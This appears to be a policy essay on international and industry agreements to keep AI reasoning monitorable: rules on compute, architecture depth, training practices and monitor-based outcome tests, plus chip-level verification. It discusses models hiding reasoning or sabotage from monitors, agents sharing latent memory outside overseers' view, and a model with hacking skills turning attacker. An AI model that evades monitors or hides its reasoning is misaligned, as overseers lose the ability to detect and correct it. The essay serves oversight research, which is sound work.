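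American policy treats AI as a race. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Because all six companies made similar commitments, each is at less of a disadvantage if it complies, but these measures do not restrict training methods or apply to Chinese developers.

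China's government also combines competition with calls for cooperation. Its 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. The two governments have agreed on at least one limit. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was easy to make because neither country wanted to give up such control, but giving up an efficient training method would be much harder.

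The United States has more room than China to give up efficiency, because it has seven to nine times as much AI computing power. If American developers gave up a 2-fold efficiency gain and Chinese developers did not, the United States would still have 3.5 to 4.5 times as much effective compute. Giving up a 10-fold gain would put it slightly behind. China has no such margin, so it would probably want something in return for holding back, such as access to more chips. Giving China more chips would reduce the lead that allowed the United States to hold back.

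Governments also have a security reason not to hold back. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, argues that superintelligence needs limits and that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If an attacker's model can find flaws that the defender's model misses, a country that chose a weaker training method might be unable to protect its hospitals, banks or power grid.

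This argument is strongest for cyber defence, where a side with more capable models can quickly use them to attack. It is a weaker case for using the most capable method everywhere. A defensive model needs particular skills, but it must also be trustworthy, because it may have access to the systems it protects. The Hugging Face incident showed that a model with strong hacking skills can become the attacker. A government could allow a few closely supervised projects to use the riskier method for defence while requiring safer training for commercial models. But a rival government would struggle to tell such a project from an attempt to win the race.

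## What an agreement on training methods would restrict

Developers or governments that wanted to hold back together would have to write down what they were giving up. A rule has to refer to something people can count or recognise, such as the amount of computation, the network's design, a particular training practice, or the finished model's results on a test. "Keep imitating people" would not work as a rule, because current models already mix imitation with other training.

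### Four kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Cap on computation | No developer uses more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model. |
| Limit on architecture | No developer trains a general-purpose model with an opaque serial depth above 20,000. |
| Ban on a training practice | No developer rewards or penalises a model for the content of its written reasoning. |
| Required outcome | No developer uses a model, even internally, unless a monitor catches 80% of its misbehaviour on agreed tests and clears 90% of innocent cases. |

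The numbers are only examples. The cap is about twice the computation of Grok 4. The limit on opaque serial depth, the longest computation without a readable step, leaves a little room above today's open models. Four borderline cases show where each clause has gaps:

| Case | Cap on computation | Limit on architecture | Ban on grading reasoning | Required outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 layers, 60 of them run twice | Allowed within the cap | Allowed, depth about 12,600 | Allowed | Depends on the tests |
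| Ordinary transformer with 250 layers | Allowed within the cap | Forbidden, depth about 20,500 | Allowed | Depends on the tests |
| Latent memory shared between agents | Allowed within the cap | Allowed if the limit applies to each model separately | Allowed | Forbidden only if tests on groups of agents reveal a problem |
| Reinforcement learning on chat ratings | Allowed within the cap | Allowed | Unclear | Depends on the tests |

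The depths come from Sheffield and colleagues' formula, which gives the looped model the same depth as an ordinary model with 154 layers. A clause that banned looping by name would forbid the looped model and allow the ordinary one, although both can do about the same amount of hidden work. A numerical limit on depth would apply equally to both, but it would eventually stop developers from building deeper ordinary transformers too.

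Restricting a method by name can also cause misunderstanding. Two companies could sign a ban on "recurrent models" and disagree about whether Astra broke it. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Tomek Korbak, now at OpenAI, who wrote that the day a frontier company trains a frontier-scale recurrent model would be among the darkest of the AI era, and that this day had not come. Since Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, Korbak must have meant a much larger amount of recurrence.

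A cap on computation does not directly restrict any of these methods. The looped model needs about 1.6 times as much computation per token as the same model without loops, so if trained up to the cap, it would have to train on about 39% less text. But a cap also makes efficiency more valuable. A developer at the cap could get the same benefit as doubling it by using a method that is twice as efficient, so a cap alone might speed up the move away from imitation.

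Agents share latent memory when they pass each other internal states instead of written messages. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that agents could communicate extensively this way while adding little to opaque serial depth. It therefore asks companies to disclose whether their agents exchange or store latent states. An architecture clause would similarly have to cover the whole group of agents and the connections between them.

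Chat ratings are the hardest case for a ban on grading reasoning, because training a model to give answers that people like can change its reasoning even if nobody grades the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues add that if raters can see the reasoning, it may influence their ratings and so affect the reward indirectly. A ban on only direct grading would miss these effects, while a broader ban could forbid much of the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Even the narrower ban would forbid the reward DeepSeek used to keep R1's reasoning in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read.

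None of the sample clauses requires developers to keep training models to imitate people. A limit on reinforcement learning's share of training computation would come closer, but developers could get around it by pretraining a new model on another model's solutions after filtering out the wrong ones. To prevent this, the rule would also have to cover where training text comes from and how developers select it.

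### Restricting the design or the result

In 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, started a discussion about how companies should word a commitment on latent reasoning and on training that grades written reasoning. He proposed a rule based on outcomes that would let companies use a model internally only if it cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after researchers have tried hard to bring out that ability. The monitor could use any method the company uses in practice, including tools that read the network's internal states.

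Hubinger thinks the two methods are dangerous almost entirely because they could help a model hide sabotage. Defenders of the methods mostly argue that oversight would still work, and a test could show whether that is true. A company whose model failed the test could improve its monitors or undo the change that made the model harder to monitor. The rule could start as a joint statement and become binding later.

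One participant replied that this would be better than no commitment, but that companies should also agree not to train models with latent reasoning at all, mainly because a company finds it much harder to reject a model after training it. By then, staff have worked on the model for months and the company wants to release it. People can dispute the test results, especially over how hard the researchers should have tried to make the model evade its monitor. Going back to an older architecture means repeating the training run, so the company would be tempted to settle for a little extra fine-tuning.

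Defenders of the outcome rule answer that a safety team can more easily get a new method removed from the next training run once there is clear evidence of harm. Without that evidence, the team has to ask colleagues to give up a promising method because of a prediction. The critic agreed that evidence would help, but doubted it would arrive before a company had committed to the method.

An invented example shows how the evidence could come too late. Suppose the amount of work a model can do without writing doubles with each generation under the old architecture and triples under the new one, and the first models of both kinds are equal. The new design is ahead by a factor of 1.5 after one more generation, 2.25 after two and 3.4 after three. If the tests can be wrong by a factor of two, the difference becomes clear only after two more generations. By then, the company may have built its whole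 research programme around the new design.

The critic also objected that tests cover only behaviours researchers already know to look for, while readable reasoning can reveal unexpected problems. OpenAI partly concedes this in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The paper's 13 evaluations each measure one aspect of a model's reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that many other properties remain untested.

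But an architecture rule has a similar weakness, because it covers only the designs its drafters thought of and doesn't address other causes of reduced monitorability. For the same study, OpenAI trained a series of increasingly deep and wide models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute. At equal ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. OpenAI trained each size only once, so the pattern is tentative, but it suggests that making models larger also makes them harder to monitor. If OpenAI is right that architecture was not the main reason Astra became harder to monitor, a ban on latent reasoning would have prevented little of that change.

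The study also suggests a remedy that does not require repeating a training run. A company that planned to run a large model with little reasoning could instead use a smaller one that reasons for longer. This would take more computation per answer and slightly reduce ability, drawbacks that OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". It would not help with tasks that only the largest model can do.

The critic suggested combining the two rules, which seems the best option. A limit on depth applies before a company has paid for a training run, and developers can calculate it with little room for dispute. An outcome rule covers what the limit misses, including shared memory and pressure from chat ratings, provided the tests are designed to detect them. The critic was also open to having companies publish monitorability results, checked by an outside party, with no pass mark. Companies could then report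 results from experimental tests that are too unreliable to decide whether a model may be used.

### Whether readable reasoning is too fragile for rules

According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that safety strategies based on keeping models' written reasoning legible will eventually fail. He thought the effort to keep it legible had been worthwhile, but called coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique about as bad a strategy as one could imagine.

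Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that developers shouldn't break a useful tool early just because it will eventually fail, especially without a replacement. Shavit also denied that the technique is unsound, saying that researchers, many of them at OpenAI, have developed ways to measure how reliable it is. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, agreed with Achiam but argued that developers must keep some way to monitor models. Roon expects that within a year, tools that read models' internal states will work as well as monitoring their written reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt does not expect strong tools of that kind so soon.

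Achiam's objection is a good reason not to make a rule about written reasoning permanent. It is a weaker argument against a temporary rule, and it barely applies to Hubinger's proposal, which accepts any monitor that works. An architecture limit could include a condition for ending it, such as independent evidence that internal monitors catch as much as reading the model's reasoning does.

### What developers have promised

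Existing statements by developers are mostly recommendations or promises by individual companies. In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several research groups asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If a developer released a model with a new architecture that made its reasoning unmonitorable, it might explain the decision in the system card. If monitorability fell during training, the developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

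The paper represents only the views of its individual authors, and it warns against firm commitments. A strict ban on grading reasoning would rule out process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers and might make models substantially safer. The authors would accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

Part of this advice has become common practice. In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak noted with approval that system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss monitorability.

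In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum turned similar advice into four recommended industry norms. The Forum's *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers publish evaluations and treat monitorability as a key safety feature, which might mean rejecting a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. The other two norms come closest to restricting training methods, but both apply only "all else equal". They say developers should prefer not to train reasoning to look nice, and should prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought until other tools offer similar insight. The brief adds that other considerations may override its recommendations.

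Competing developers consider latent reasoning only when they expect it to make models better or cheaper, so all else is rarely equal. OpenAI released Astra about seven months after the brief, and nobody could say with confidence whether recurrent depth violated the norm.

OpenAI also describes an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. This bans a training practice, but Pachocki acknowledges that the line between reasoning and supervised output is getting harder to draw. In the Astra system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further losses in monitoring beyond a limit. This rule restricts an outcome, but OpenAI gives no number for the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell when the rule applies. The exception for new ways of showing that alignment generalises leaves further room for judgement.

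After the report about Astra, several OpenAI researchers called for a shared commitment but differed on its form. Jasmine Wang wanted a cross-company standard against neuralese, while Micah Carroll wanted shared bounds on monitorability. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, had already examined what governments could do. A companion post, *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, explains that they focused on new architectures because internal states are still very hard to interpret.

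As a first step, Redwood Research proposes that companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Companies would also publish a policy on which architectures they consider risky and how they weigh performance against monitorability. These disclosures would provide the information needed to set a sensible limit, but would not themselves forbid anything.

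The joint commitment that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 did not take up these proposals. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that its four points focus on independent audits and internal controls. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that board reviews are also due in January. The published accounts mention no limit on architectures or training practices.

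A standards body could eventually adopt an outcome rule. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating such a body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay in which Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. But these tests would come after training, when the critic of Hubinger's proposal expects companies to be least willing to reject a model.

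### What the law restricts

No major AI law in force appears to ban an architecture or a way of rewarding models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Crossing that threshold is legal, but the developer must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. Constantin notes that under the EU's code of practice, developers report on monitorability to the AI Office, the Union's regulator for such models. A developer can meet this reporting duty with a model that is hard to monitor. California's SB 53 likewise requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

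Pending American proposals would mainly give the government more power over finished models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would set up evaluations and let a new regulator block dangerous models. One is the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, and another is the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A regulator with that power could reject a model because nobody could follow its reasoning, which would amount to an outcome rule. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating development itself, since it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit would not by itself favour one training method over another.

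Copyright and privacy law can limit which human-made data a developer may use for training. These limits mainly affect imitation-based training. A developer needs less of the data these laws cover when a model learns from its own attempts at mathematics or programming, so existing law, if anything, adds slightly to the pressure to move away from imitation.

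## Whether compliance could be checked

A company or state that gives up a profitable training method will want evidence that its rivals have given it up too. Inspectors who know how many chips a data centre holds can put an upper limit on how much computation it has done, but finding out which training method the chips were running is much harder.

### Why computation is easier to check than a method

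Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced logic, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. The chips also use a lot of power. About 10,000 H100-class chips draw 10 megawatts, roughly the power use of the smallest facility that satellite images reliably reveal.

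Once inspectors have counted the chips, they can estimate the computation:

operations = chips · peak speed of each chip · utilisation · time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is the only term that is hard to observe, and it cannot exceed 1, so the formula always gives an upper limit.

A training method leaves no comparable trace. The same chips can run permitted and forbidden training, and only the code and data differ. The core of GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm, is a one-line formula that an engineer can memorise, so no developer could prove that it had destroyed every copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole scheme on accounting for chip use, partly because algorithms and stored data take up so little physical space.

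### What inspectors could learn about a method

A chip registry records who owns each chip from the factory onward, and site visits confirm that the chips are at their registered locations. Neither shows what the chips compute, but every other check depends on both, because inspectors can't learn about hidden chips from the logs of known ones. Inspectors could also restrict the cables between chips, since with the algorithms of 2025, training needed much faster connections than running a finished model. But this restriction would probably affect pretraining more than reinforcement learning, which can generate its attempts on scattered machines, so it could push developers away from imitation.

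Saved weights could reveal much more. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a procedure with four steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and records a hash, a short code that in practice only that exact copy could produce.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with its settings, its data in order, and regular checkpoints of the weights.
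3. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes, and ask for the transcript that accounts for each one.
4. On computers that both sides trust, they repeat a few short stretches of the training and test whether

 ‖W − W′‖ < ε

 where W is the checkpoint the developer reported, W′ is the one the inspectors obtained, and ε allows for small differences between machines.

The sample can be small. If a forbidden run uses a share q of the chips, and a chip in the run holds an incriminating copy with probability v, the number of inspections needed to catch it with probability p is

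s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q · v)

Suppose a run uses 4,030 of a company's 100,000 chips for a year, and 95% of those chips hold such a copy when inspectors arrive. About 60 inspections over the year would then give a 90% chance of catching the run.

A genuine training transcript would show which method was used, and Shavit lists the fraction of steps trained by reinforcement learning among the things inspectors could determine. But inspectors would have to tell genuine transcripts from fakes. Researchers have already fooled early versions of the test for this, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version as an open problem. One defence is to make developers commit to their settings and data before training begins, but this is hard to extend to reinforcement learning because the model generates its attempts during training. Inspectors could replay stored attempts, but they would also have to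 confirm that the model wrote them and that the rewards came from the declared source.

Another approach is a proof of training data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). For a short time after training on an example, a model fits it better than it otherwise would, and inspectors can look for this effect in a checkpoint. The test can help confirm that a developer trained on the text it declared, but it cannot show whether a person or another model wrote that text, or how the developer selected it.

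Physical signals can indicate the kind of work a chip is doing without exposing code or data. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97% accuracy in distinguishing training from other work using one chip's power draw. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) do something similar in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, using readings that chips already produce. Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that both classifiers did much worse when workloads were disguised in some ways they had not encountered.

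Kimpson instead recorded the electric current of one chip during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor detected all 188 hidden training episodes in a day of recordings, after a median of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The check fails without warning if an operator corrupts the reference recordings. There is also little evidence so far that it could identify the training method, because the test used one chip and a very small model, and none of the workloads was reinforcement learning. A monitor like this might detect that a chip said to be serving customers is also training, but reinforcement learning and ordinary fine-tuning could look alike. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that this kind of classification will eventually need support from tests of a model's capabilities or outputs.

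Recording the data that chips exchange would give more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to capture a cluster's traffic without either side having to trust the other's processors. Inspectors would still need a way to work out from the recording which algorithm had run.

Secure hardware could in principle verify compliance. A chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) outlines checks that would keep the code and data confidential. But a state would have unlimited physical access to its own chips and strong reasons to break their protections. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips are strong enough, and estimate that replacing just four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

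People can describe a method directly because they worked on it. If each of n insiders independently has a probability r of reporting a breach, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − r)^n

OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each person who knew of a breach had a 1% chance of revealing it, a breach known to all 287 would have a 94% chance of coming out, but one known to ten people would have only a 10% chance. These figures assume that insiders decide independently, which real insiders don't, and a state can choose loyal ones and watch them. Automation also reduces the number of people who need to know.

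### Two rules for one data centre

Suppose an agreement sets two limits for a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. No training run may use more than 10²⁷ operations, and reinforcement learning may account for no more than a tenth of the computation used to train each model.

At full speed, the centre performs 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day and needs 116 days to reach the compute cap. At a more realistic utilisation of 40%, it needs 289 days. Inspectors who confirm the number of chips can therefore rule out a breach during the first 116 days (58 if the chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers) without knowing what the chips are computing. After that, they need to know how much of the computation went into any one model.

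The limit on reinforcement learning is different because a developer could exceed it without changing the total computation. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy the whole centre for about 145 days at 40% utilisation, and reinforcement learning could take up no more than 14 or 15 of those days. A developer could double that share and shorten pretraining by two weeks to compensate.

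| What inspectors must establish | For the compute cap | For the reinforcement learning limit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes | Yes |
| Which earlier model a run started from | Yes, or a developer could report one long run as several short ones | Yes |
| Whether a chip was training or generating text | Only if the centre had time to exceed the cap | Yes, and what happened to the text |
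| The loss function and the source of rewards | No | Yes |
| Who or what wrote the training text, and how the developer selected it | No | Yes |

Even complete and truthful logs might not be enough to check compliance. Suppose a developer has a model write solutions to programming problems, keeps the one in 20 that passes a test, and trains a new model to predict the accepted text. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes about 6. Each accepted token therefore requires 20 · 2 = 40 operations per parameter for generation and 6 for training. The log would list 87% of this work as inference, 13% as text prediction and none as reinforcement learning, even though repeating the cycle would reward the model for correct results.

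The agreement could count all computation spent generating and filtering training text as reinforcement learning. That rule would also cover a developer who has a model rephrase web pages and discards the bad results, although this practice is much closer to imitation. To distinguish it from reinforcement learning, inspectors would have to judge how the developer selected each body of text.

Distillation creates a similar gap. A developer could train a model on the outputs of another that had gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning, perhaps before the agreement began or in a country outside it. The new model's own share of reinforcement learning would be zero, even though it would behave much like its teacher. The agreement could count the teacher's reinforcement learning toward the student's total, but inspectors would then have to trace the training text to its source. Some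 of that text would also enter the training data unintentionally, through ordinary web pages.

Distillation can also weaken a compute cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a finding by Pistillo and Villalobos that a developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a smaller student model trained below the threshold. A cap on all training, rather than on the models companies sell, would still apply to the teacher as long as the chips used to train it were under inspection.

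### Checking architecture through interviews

A limit on architecture should be easier to verify than a limit on reinforcement learning, because a model's design is a definite fact that many employees know. But inspectors may not be able to determine the design from the saved weights alone. The weights of a looped model, for example, don't show how many times the loop runs, so inspectors would also need the code or some measure of the computation per token.

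Redwood Research wants companies to report opaque serial depth, and in September 2026 it proposed a way to check these reports while keeping such designs secret. Outside evaluators would check them without needing to see the architecture. Interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements to the evaluator could be enough. A company could also give each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, which would reveal less about the design than an exact description.

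The proposal includes a second measure as a backup to depth. Companies would measure how much a new design improves a model's ability without written reasoning and compare that with the model's overall improvement. If ability without written reasoning rose disproportionately, that would suggest the design makes hidden reasoning easier. Evaluators would receive the company's unredacted test results and run their own experiments, ideally about every six months. In some experiments, they would train a model to pursue a forbidden side task without revealing it in its reasoning, to find out how well it could evade a monitor if it tried.

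Companies could begin this kind of reporting without new hardware. Six of them have promised to hire outside auditors, who might take it on. Reporting suits companies in a country that protects whistleblowers better than it suits rival states, because an employee who reports a secret state project may go to prison, not just lose a job. The proposal covers architecture and monitorability rather than the amount of reinforcement learning, so a company could comply fully while expanding that training as much as it liked.

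### A draft treaty that restricts research

The most detailed proposal for international control of AI methods comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with present techniques would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about one five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips into declared facilities.

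The draft also caps further training of existing models at 10²³ operations, which would indirectly limit reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's training of R1 after pretraining would have exceeded this cap, using about 1.7 × 10²³ operations if the chips ran as efficiently as they did for V3.

Scher and colleagues add restrictions on research because efficiency gains erode a compute cap. They use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. A project that needs 10,000 chips today would then need 10,000/3ᵗ chips after t years, even if the chips themselves did not improve:

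| Years from now | Chips needed | How easily governments could find them, by the draft's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | Probably fairly easily |
| 2 | 1,100 | Unclear |
| 4 | 120 | Close to the size at which it becomes quite difficult |
| 6 | 14 | Small enough that owners need not declare them |

At the newer estimate of fourfold a year, the project would fall below the 16-chip limit in less than five years. A single invention can also remove years of this margin at once. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. If a move away from imitation brought a tenfold gain, developers under the same cap could immediately build models that would otherwise have taken about two years of ordinary progress.

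Under the draft, governments would ban research that makes general-purpose models substantially more capable or cheaper to train, and work on training methods designed to avoid monitoring. Medical, scientific and other specialised applications would remain legal. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods for medium-sized training runs, for example those on a published list. The list could in principle include text prediction and exclude reinforcement learning or latent reasoning, though relabelled data would remain a problem.

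Governments would check compliance with the research ban mainly by monitoring people. They would interview researchers, track where those with relevant experience work, and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a small enough group to follow. They are less confident about monitoring alternative approaches to AI, which might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. The "brain-like" systems that Byrnes expects, with no text pretraining, might be of this kind, in which case the most complete departure from imitation would also be the hardest to detect.

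The draft acknowledges that it has little political support at present. It would also stop the largest pretraining runs along with everything else, so it is far broader than a government would need if it only wanted developers to stay with imitation.

### Secrecy, intrusion and hidden projects

Companies and governments have good reasons to keep inspectors away from their code. An inspector who learns a rival's more efficient method cannot forget it, so a careless inspection could spread the method it was meant to restrict. Shavit proposes trusted clusters as a remedy, as do Baker and colleagues. The developer's confidential files would enter a sealed facility, which would run agreed tests and release only a small amount of information, such as a pass or a fail. This suits questions with a fixed answer, such as the number of training steps, but works less well for deciding whether a body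 of text amounts to disguised reinforcement learning, which may require an expert to read the text and ask further questions.

Controls on research intrude on individuals as well as companies. Tracking researchers' employment and questioning them about their work would give governments powers they could use for other purposes. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate power and hinder innovation, and they decline to recommend better lie detectors because they could be abused. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a risk of authoritarian misuse but consider uncontrolled development more dangerous, including in its potential for such misuse.

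Hidden projects limit every scheme for checking compliance. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the other 4.5 million belong to known countries or smaller companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as a breach comes to need less computation. Monitoring declared facilities and tracking new chips hold up better, because inspectors can check each chip however small the forbidden project becomes.

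These weaknesses matter more for a limit on methods than for a compute cap. Breaking a cap in secret requires enough chips for an entire training run. A developer could break the limit on reinforcement learning with far fewer hidden chips, by pretraining openly in a declared facility and doing only the extra reinforcement learning in secret.

### How soon verification could be ready

Inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology and could start soon after an agreement. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, three based on people and three on hardware. However, they expect that determined states could evade the hardware layers until much more research is done. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that could resist tampering by a state. Manufacturing new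 chips or refitting old ones would take longer still. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that most mechanisms available now are poorly suited to a treaty, and that the most suitable ones still need research or are speculative.

Proposals for verification also focus more on chips than on methods. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them, including Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Seven call for on-site inspectors, four for cryptographic proofs of training, and three for re-running declared work. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, which would let researchers test such checks before a treaty depended on them.

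Because algorithms and chips keep improving, Baker and colleagues do not expect verification to prevent any particular capability indefinitely. They see it as a way to oversee the most advanced models long enough for governments to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. An agreement on training methods could serve the same temporary purpose, but only if it began before the necessary checks were fully reliable.
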